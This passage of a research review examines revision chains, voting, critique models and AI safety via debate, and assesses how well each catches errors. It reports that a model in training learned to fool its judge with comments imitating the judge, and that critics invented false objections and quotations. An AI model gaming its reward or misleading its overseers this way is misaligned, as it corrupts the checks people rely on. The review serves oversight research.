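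The clinical study shows how copying and shared errors can combine. Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues showed Gemini the same wrong reading from two peers for each of 35 chest X-rays. Gemini repeated the peers' answer on 97–100% of the images, but it also gave that answer on 40–46% when working alone. Hiding the peers' answers would therefore have prevented only a little over half of the errors.

### Revising or voting

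A developer could use the compute for one revision to get a new, independent answer instead, and count it as a vote. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* compared revising with answering again. On multiple-choice mathematics questions, revision was not significantly better for any of the five models, and it was slightly worse for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On the film ratings, it was significantly worse for all five.

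Revision can still improve a vote. On the mathematics questions, a vote among the five models was right 85.1% of the time before they revised their answers and 88.9% afterwards. On questions about the order of events, the vote's accuracy rose from 51.6% to 53.6%, but the error of the combined film ratings increased. The second vote took twice as many answers, so these comparisons are not at equal computation. DeepSeek-R1 alone scored 94.8% on the mathematics questions at its first attempt, better than either vote.

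Two papers from 2025 examined groups of models that read each other's answers and revised their own over several rounds. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li found that majority voting accounted for most of the gains usually credited to discussion on seven benchmarks. They also proved that, in their model of the process, a round of discussion doesn't change the expected probability of a right answer, because shifts towards and away from the truth cancel on average. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield found that discussion could lower accuracy, because models often gave up right answers after reading a peer's faulty reasoning.

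The proof by Choi and colleagues applies to models that can learn only from each other's opinions. It does not rule out a benefit when a reviewer has a document or test result that the others lack. When all reviewers have the same information, though, there is little reason to use revision before trying a vote.

The way a developer combines separate answers also matters. In the loan experiment, Bajaj and colleagues compared their chains with four separate judgments that a fifth copy of the model combined into a decision. With Llama 3.2 3B, this judge approved 95% of applicants with low credit scores and 100% of those with high scores, while the chains approved 73% and 88%. Llama 3.1 70B did not have this problem. The small judge was probably the cause, and counting the four verdicts might have worked better.

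### Different models, hidden answers and tests

Using different models is not enough to make a chain correct errors. When models in *Reflection or Re-Generation?* revised each other's film ratings, they nearly always made them worse. On the mathematics questions, only DeepSeek-R1, by far the strongest of the five, improved most of the others' answers. Human reviewers improved answers from almost every source, or at least did no net harm, even when the model's first rating was more accurate than their own would have been. This is a reason to put people late in a chain, although these reviewers saw a single earlier answer rather than several that agreed.

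Hiding earlier answers prevents copying. In the loan experiment, the order of the roles no longer mattered once the agents judged separately. In the song experiment, groups of agents that could not see the counts made almost identical choices overall.

A developer can also hide the other models' answers after the discussion. Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues built a "referee" that asks a model the same question again without showing it the discussion, and raises an alarm if the model had agreed with its peers but now answers differently. On X-rays, it caught 75–79% of the cases in which a model had adopted its peers' wrong reading, and raised false alarms in 13–21% of the others. A program that only read the discussion raised false alarms in 94% of X-ray cases. Each check requires one extra answer from the model, but the correct answer isn't needed. The referee can't detect errors the models share,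 because a model that makes the same mistake in private doesn't trigger an alarm.

Tests can stop a reviewer from spoiling a good answer. Reitich had a model revise 357 programs that already passed their tests. The revisions broke 28 of them, and 100 when the model also saw helper material that another model had written. If the developer had run the tests after each revision and restored the old program whenever the new one failed, they would have kept all 100 working programs. This rule reduces the spoil rate to zero for anything the tests cover, but it doesn't prevent flaws that the tests miss.

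Retrieved documents may also help. In Jamshidi and colleagues' comparison, a single response based on retrieved documents had a factual accuracy of 0.798, compared with 0.769 at the end of the three-model chain, although it contained more unsupported claims by their score. Hussain and Nielbo expect, but did not test, that looking things up or using a tool would make models better at both keeping right answers and accepting corrections.

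### The missing experiment

None of these experiments compares a chain with a vote that uses the same resources while varying the information reviewers have. Galanis's markets came close, but neither they nor the trading experiment had a comparison group in which everyone had the same facts.

A better test would give groups of five AI reviewers questions with known answers, such as whether a program contains a particular flaw. In half of the groups, each reviewer would receive a different piece of evidence, and in the other half all five would receive the same piece. Half of the groups of each kind would take turns revising one shared probability, which each reviewer could leave unchanged. In the remaining groups, reviewers would make separate estimates, which would then be averaged. A random half of all the groups could also run tests on the program. Every group would get the same total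 computing budget.

The chains should start from estimates that real models have produced, some right and some wrong. At every turn, the experimenters would record how often reviewers repair wrong estimates and how often they spoil right ones. They would also ask some reviewers the same question in private to measure copying. They would need to repeat the experiment with several models, both alone and in mixed groups.

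If chains repaired early errors only when reviewers had separate evidence or could run tests, the herding in the loan and song experiments would be due to the lack of such evidence or tests, and a developer could fix it by supplying them. If chains kept early errors even then, the developer would do better to collect the evidence separately and combine it without letting the models see each other's estimates.

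## Do critique and debate expose errors that plain revision misses?

In an ordinary chain, a reviewer can pass an estimate along after a quick glance, without having to look for flaws. Critique and debate both require a participant to look for them. In critique, a model must point to a specific error, such as a function that never checks the length of its input, and a person or model then revises the answer. In debate, two models defend opposing answers before a judge.

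The research organisation Ought ran relay experiments, in which people took short turns on one problem with no opponent. The relays resemble Ought's idea of "factored cognition", which *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes as a person splitting a hard task into pieces that each take a manageable time. People who inherit a half-finished solution can fix a mistake in it, but they have no special reason to search for one, and on a short turn they may prefer to build on what is there. One could test whether an opponent helps by running the same relay with and without somebody paid to expose errors.

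### Critics that help people find flaws

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models to criticise summaries of stories and articles. They had people write some summaries with a deliberate flaw that would be hard to spot. Other people then reviewed the summaries for problems, either unaided or with eight of the model's criticisms. These reviewers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with the criticisms and 27% without them.

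The people who had written the flawed summaries considered 71% of the criticisms valid when reviewers had help and 73% when they did not, so the share of false alarms hardly changed. But reviewers with help made more criticisms. Valid criticisms per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96, which implies that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that critiques code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT, and CriticGPT caught many more of them than other experienced contractors, who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program. When the errors were ChatGPT's own, people preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases.

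CriticGPT also reported imaginary bugs and trivial faults much more often than people did. When contractors edited its critiques, the edited versions caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and contained fewer false alarms, though still more than critiques by people alone. The contractors deleted the model's comments more often than they added their own. This could be a form of anchoring, in which someone given a list of possible bugs checks the list instead of the program.

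McAleese and colleagues also came close to comparing critique with a plain second review. They took ChatGPT answers that one reviewer had rated "flawless" and had CriticGPT look for problems. When it reported one, a second reviewer who saw the critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases, compared with 6% for second reviewers without a critique.

These figures probably exaggerate the benefit, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem. If it reported problems in a quarter of the answers, reviewers would have lowered the ratings of 6% of all answers, the same share as without critiques. Some reviewers may also have believed false criticisms.

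False alarms become a bigger problem as the AI system improves. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 programs are flawed, and that a critic reports a flaw in 80% of the flawed programs and 20% of the sound ones. It raises 40 correct alarms and 190 false ones. A developer who rejected every program with an alarm would lose almost five sound programs for each flawed one they caught, so somebody has to check the critic's work.

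### Suspecting an error without being able to name it

Requiring reviewers to name a specific error also has a drawback. Saunders and colleagues compared models' ability to detect flawed answers with their ability to describe the flaws, and found no clear sign that the gap between the two narrowed in larger models. In plain revision, a model that detects a possible error can lower the estimate from 0.80 to 0.60 without giving a reason. If it has to name the error first, its doubt may go unrecorded. A developer could avoid this by asking critics for a probability as well as a criticism.

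It is also unclear whether critique beats plain revision when a model improves its own work. Saunders and colleagues had models revise summaries with and without a critique. Revisions based on a critique seemed better only when the model wrote several critiques and used the one it rated most helpful. A developer could instead use that extra computation to generate eight plain revisions and keep the best, which did at least as well and possibly better. The results were noisy and the models date from 2022, but the comparison suggests that gains attributed to critique may come from making more attempts.

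### The theory of debate

A criticism can be wrong, and so can the reply to it. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) propose using debate to follow these "flaws of flaws" until the remaining question is simple enough for a person to judge. Two AI systems state their answers and take turns making short statements. A human then picks a winner, and training rewards each system for winning.

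In one example of debate, someone asks where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, but Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge now has to settle only one small point, not everything else about Alaska and Bali. Switching to Hawaii wouldn't help Alice, because it would concede that Bali was a good reply to her first answer. In a chain of corrections, by contrast, a reviewer can replace the shared estimate without saying what was wrong with it.

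Irving and colleagues base their hopes on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They support it with a theorem about PSPACE, the large class of problems that came up in Rohin Shah's comparison of debate with market making. Let H(q, x, y) be the judge's verdict on question q after statement x from Alice and statement y from Bob, where 1 means that Alice wins. Alice can be sure of winning a debate of two statements if

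∃x ∀y: H(q, x, y) = 1,

which means that there is some x for which the judge sides with her whatever y Bob chooses. Without Bob's statement, the formula describes NP, the problems with solutions that the judge can check directly. Each additional statement adds another "there is" or "for every" and allows for harder problems. If the number of statements can grow as a polynomial in the length of the question, perfect debaters can lead the judge to the right answer on any problem in PSPACE.

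The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly, however much computation that takes. It also assumes the judge applies a fixed procedure without mistakes, and it lets the designer choose a procedure to suit the problem. A developer has to rely on human judges, who tire, misread arguments and have opinions of their own. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will produce debaters who play perfectly. Irving and colleagues describe the result as an analogy and say only experiments can show whether debate works with people.

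"AI Safety via Debate" reports an experiment with images of handwritten digits. Two programs argued about which digit an image showed by revealing pixels to a judge, also a simple program. With six pixels revealed, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but could not lie about a pixel's colour, so the judge could trust each piece of evidence. When debaters argue in words, the judge cannot trust the evidence in this way unless it can check the quotations and test results.

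### Arguments with a flaw that neither side can find

A dishonest debater can exploit the honest one's limited ability to search. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* credits Beth Barnes (2020) with identifying this problem of "obfuscated arguments", which had appeared unplanned in experiments. Suppose Alice defends a false claim with a 100-step argument that has exactly one wrong step. Each step looks plausible, and neither debater can tell which one is wrong. Bob, the honest debater, may be certain that the conclusion is false, but under the original rules he has to choose a step to attack. If he guesses, he picks a correct step 99% of the time, and the judge sees Alice defend a true statement.

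In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) had already designed protocols in which an honest debater needs only a realistic amount of computation, even against an opponent with vastly more. However, the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge, which for a large program would mean explaining why every part of the code works.

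Prover-estimator debate keeps the short format and changes Bob's task. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into smaller ones, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each. Alice then picks one and argues that Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

In the example, Bob can give each of the 100 steps a probability of 0.99. Each estimate is reasonable on its own, but together they imply that, on average, one step is wrong, which is enough to ruin the argument. To win, Alice must show that a particular estimate is wrong. If she doesn't know where the flaw is either, she can't reliably do this, so Bob wins without having found it. The protocol thus lets an opponent act on a suspicion they cannot turn into a specific criticism, much as plain revision does.

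An honest Alice can lose in the same way. Suppose all 100 steps are correct and the conclusion needs every one. Bob can still give each a probability of 0.99, and the difference between 0.99 and 1 is too small for her to win on. The protocol therefore protects only "stable" arguments, in which small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't change the conclusion. A program with many overlapping tests could have a stable argument for its security even if no single test is decisive. If the only available argument is unstable, the protocol rejects a true claim, but it doesn't accept a false one.

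An early version of the proof defined stability incorrectly, which caused an error in the main theorem. The July 2026 version corrects the definition. Under its assumptions, an honest estimator wins on average while using not much more computation than a dishonest prover. The proof still assumes that human judgment is right about the smallest claims.

### When debate beats a single adviser

Experiments usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which one AI adviser argues for an answer and the judge decides whether to believe it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that judges were less accurate with a single adviser than with a debate in studies by Michael and colleagues (2023), Khan and colleagues (2024) and Kenton and colleagues (2024). In all three studies, the researchers told the adviser to defend a wrong answer half the time.

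Khan and colleagues tested debate with questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. Debate helped the judges, partly because debaters could show them the relevant passages. Judges were also more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. The 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues also covered mathematics, coding and logic problems that the judges could read in full. On those problems, debate had a smaller advantage over a single adviser, and judges who saw a debate did not consistently do better than judges who answered without help.

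An adviser that must defend a wrong answer half the time is also a weak baseline for debate, because a judge who always believed it would be right only 50% of the time, however capable the adviser. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used a fairer comparison. A strong model solved a programming problem or an abstract puzzle and argued for its solution. In the debates, a critic also spoke and could agree or disagree with the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct.

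The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's score, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. It also shows how often judges who reached the right verdict had checked the solution themselves instead of summarising what others said.

| Strong model and judge | Task | Change in score with debate (points) | Judges who checked, adviser only | Judges who checked, debate |
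|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

In the first three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. In the last two, the critic was no better, and the judges checked less once a critic had spoken. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate needs both a critic with something to add and a judge who treats criticism as a claim to verify. With only five pairs, the experiment can't separate the effects of these two conditions from each other or from those of general ability. The first result also depends on the wording of the instruction, since the gain fell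 to 7.3 points under a simpler one.

Where debate helped, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the incorrect solutions and rejected about as many correct ones as before. This matters most when the verdicts serve as rewards in training. On the coding problems, a second independent adviser helped less than a critic did. The benefit seems to come from having someone assess the solution, not just from adding another speaker.

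### Critiques of critiques

Another model can check a critic's work by criticising the critique. This is itself a chain, in which each participant responds to the latest argument and nobody challenges the last one. Early versions used the second model as a filter. Saunders and colleagues had a model rate critiques for helpfulness, and only the selected critiques improved its summaries. McAleese and colleagues used a similar rating to choose among critiques of different lengths, because longer ones caught more bugs but also invented more.

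Letting the original speaker reply to the critic has had mixed results. In experiments by Elasky and colleagues, judges who read only the solution and the critic's opening statement did as well as judges who read the full debate, and the verdicts matched in 94–99% of cases where debate helped. A developer who wants one verdict per answer could therefore stop after the first critique.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested replies during training, when a model has many chances to learn to fool the judge. A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model was trained on mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. In one version, the judge read only the solution. In another, the model being trained also acted as a critic and was rewarded when the judge rejected the solution.

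Without a critic, the model learned to persuade the judge instead of solving the problem. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included comments that imitated the judge or a critic. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked slightly higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6%, and stayed near its peak for much longer. A model trained with the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. But training with a critic took more steps, and in early tests a critic that did not learn alongside the model did not help.

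With the ordinary judge, letting the solver reply to the critic did not help further. Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words. The weakened judge failed to catch the critic inventing quotations from the solution and wrongly claiming that the solver had misread the problem. When the solver could reply, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics, and the solver was nearly as accurate as it had been with the ordinary judge and a single critique.

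A critique of a critique is probably most useful when the judge can't check the first critique unaided but can follow the reply to it. Elasky's judges either checked the critic's claims themselves or had a critic with little to add, so replies could not help much. The replies in Kenton's experiment were not examples of good argument, since the solver also learned to use capital letters and accuse the critic. They still helped, perhaps because they pointed the judge back to the disputed lines.

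Critiques also need a length limit. When Kenton and colleagues set none, the critic wrote more and more and soon won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Similar work by Wells and colleagues, also from 2026, found that debate training made solutions more accurate while critics learned to mislead the judge with false objections. Rewarding an opponent for winning gives it a reason to invent flaws as well as look for real ones. In Kenton's experiment, even critics instructed to confirm correct solutions rarely did so by the end of training.

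### What human judges do with a debate

The judges in those experiments were all AI models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested 507 people on questions about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half started with a false general belief about the topic. Participants chose between two statements, read an exchange written by copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

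Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate, and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who questioned a single adviser. The adviser defended the false statement in half of the sessions, as in the older studies. The debate group started below chance and so had more room to improve, which weakens the comparison between the groups. With fewer than 100 people in each group, the nine-point difference in final accuracy could also easily be luck. No group answered a second time without a debate or an adviser.

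The same study gave debates to AI judges, and the results varied.

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after it | Repairs needed per spoiled answer, as a ratio of rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 5.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 5.8 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 6.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 11.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 13.1 |

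The last column uses the earlier arithmetic to give the ratio of repair rate to spoil rate at which accuracy would stay the same. A debate could improve people's accuracy even if it made them somewhat more likely to abandon a right answer than a wrong one. For Claude Sonnet 4, the repair rate had to be almost six times the spoil rate to keep accuracy from falling. Much of the difference between people and the models may come from how little the models had left to correct, although the paper's title suggests that people are better at learning from debates.

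This can't be the whole explanation. Carro and colleagues also told the models to hold a true or false belief about the topic, which lowered their accuracy to about 50%. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by about 10 points and GPT-4o's by 7, but didn't improve Claude Sonnet 4's. But these models may have kept to a false belief because they were told to, not because they were mistaken.

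Pooling people's independent judgments worked well after the debate. A vote weighted by confidence was right 65.3% of the time, up from 45.8% before the debate. Letting people discuss the question after reading the debate did not improve the results further. A developer who can afford several human judges should probably show each of them the debate and count their votes before they talk to each other. Judgments made with at least 85 out of 100 confidence were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% overall, but only about 28% of judgments reached that level.

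People also respond to the way a debater argues. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged debates about detective stories with known culprits. Giving one side a more manipulative style moved verdicts towards that side by about 9 percentage points, whether or not that side was right. The researchers had kept only examples that swayed at least one AI judge, so manipulation might have less effect in a typical debate, but a model trained to win could find styles that work better.

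The judges in this study were also more accurate when the truthful side spoke first. But that side always went first in two of the stories and second in the other two, so differences between the stories may explain the result. Judges who cited physical evidence for their decision were right more often than those who cited motive or opportunity. Liu and colleagues suggest directing judges towards physical evidence, which would also make them more like the judges in Elasky's experiments who checked solutions themselves.

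### Questions of judgment and shared errors

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) doubt that debate and similar methods can handle an overseer's most important question, whether the next AI system is safe to use. They imagine AI agents doing most of the research on this question and a developer combining the results into one probability. Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate, co-wrote the paper.

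The first objection to debate is that dividing a hard question into smaller ones may still leave matters of judgment. For example, a judge may have to decide how far the results of an experiment on one model apply to another. No test can settle this, and experts may disagree, but the theory of debate requires the judge to be right about the last small question.

This seriously limits the theory, but it is no reason to prefer plain revision, because a reviewer who revises a probability has to make the same judgments with less help. Bowkis and colleagues accept that dividing the question is useful if the parts are easier to judge than the whole. Whether they are easier probably varies a great deal. A failing test can often settle a dispute about a program, but a dispute about an AI system's motives may end with two plausible interpretations.

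Their second objection concerns errors that several pieces of evidence share. Suppose ten experiments test for signs that an AI system is dangerous, and each would miss a dangerous system 30% of the time. If their errors are independent, all ten would miss it about six times in a million. But if there is a 10% chance that they all rely on the same false assumption, and this assumption would make every experiment miss the danger, the chance that all ten fail is at least 10%.

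Debating the experiments one at a time would not reveal this, because each could be sound apart from the shared assumption. Accurate probabilities for the separate claims are not enough either. If ten claims each have a probability of 0.9, the probability that all ten are true could be anything from 0 to 0.9, depending on how they are related. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing methods, including debate, have no satisfactory way to account for these relations.

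A critic who reads all ten reports could identify the shared assumption as a specific error, which a reviewer who only adjusts the final number might never do. But a critic with the same training may make the same assumption. Training can also make the remaining errors harder to find, because it rewards work that human reviewers approve of and so favours mistakes they overlook. Human science often recovers from such mistakes when later experiments fail, but a developer who wrongly concludes that a dangerous system is safe may not get a chance to correct the mistake.

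The objection is therefore strongest against using debate to certify that an AI system is safe, and weaker against using it to check a single answer whose flaw someone can demonstrate.

### Comparing the methods on the same errors

No study in this literature compares plain revision, critique, debate and independent pooling on the same planted errors with equal resources. Saunders and colleagues compared plain revision with critique using roughly equal computation, but judged the results by which summary people preferred. Elasky and colleagues compared debate with a single critique and a single adviser, but had no group that revised or voted. Carro and colleagues combined debate with voting, but had no group of the same size that voted after reconsidering the question.

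Each comparison therefore leaves open whether the favoured method found errors that the others would miss, or simply used more effort. How much pooling appears to help depends on the panel. As with Kohli's nine judges, the best vote among three small AI judges in *SLMJury* (2026) barely beat the best single judge. It was right 89.61% of the time, 0.06 percentage points more.

A fair test could compare four methods on the same mix of sound programs and research reports and ones with known flaws, giving each method the same budget for computation and human time. In plain revision, reviewers would revise a shared probability in turn, while in pooling each would give a private one. In critique, critics would have to name an error before somebody revised the estimate, and in debate, debaters would argue before a judge. To detect a difference between catching 60% and 70% of the flaws, the test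 would need about 350 flawed items per method, and a similar number of sound ones to measure false alarms.

The kinds of errors would matter as much as the number. Some should be easy to demonstrate, such as a program that fails on a particular input. Others should lie within a long argument, where a reviewer might suspect a mistake but be unable to find it. A third group should repeat the same false assumption across several reports. The researchers should also take some errors from real AI output.

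If critique beat plain revision only on errors that are easy to demonstrate, a developer would still need plain probabilities to record suspicions about the rest. If debate caught no more errors than a single critique that cost the same, the developer could spend the money for extra rounds on a second critic with different training. If every method missed the assumption that several reports shared, the developer would need evidence from outside those reports before trusting any estimate based on them.
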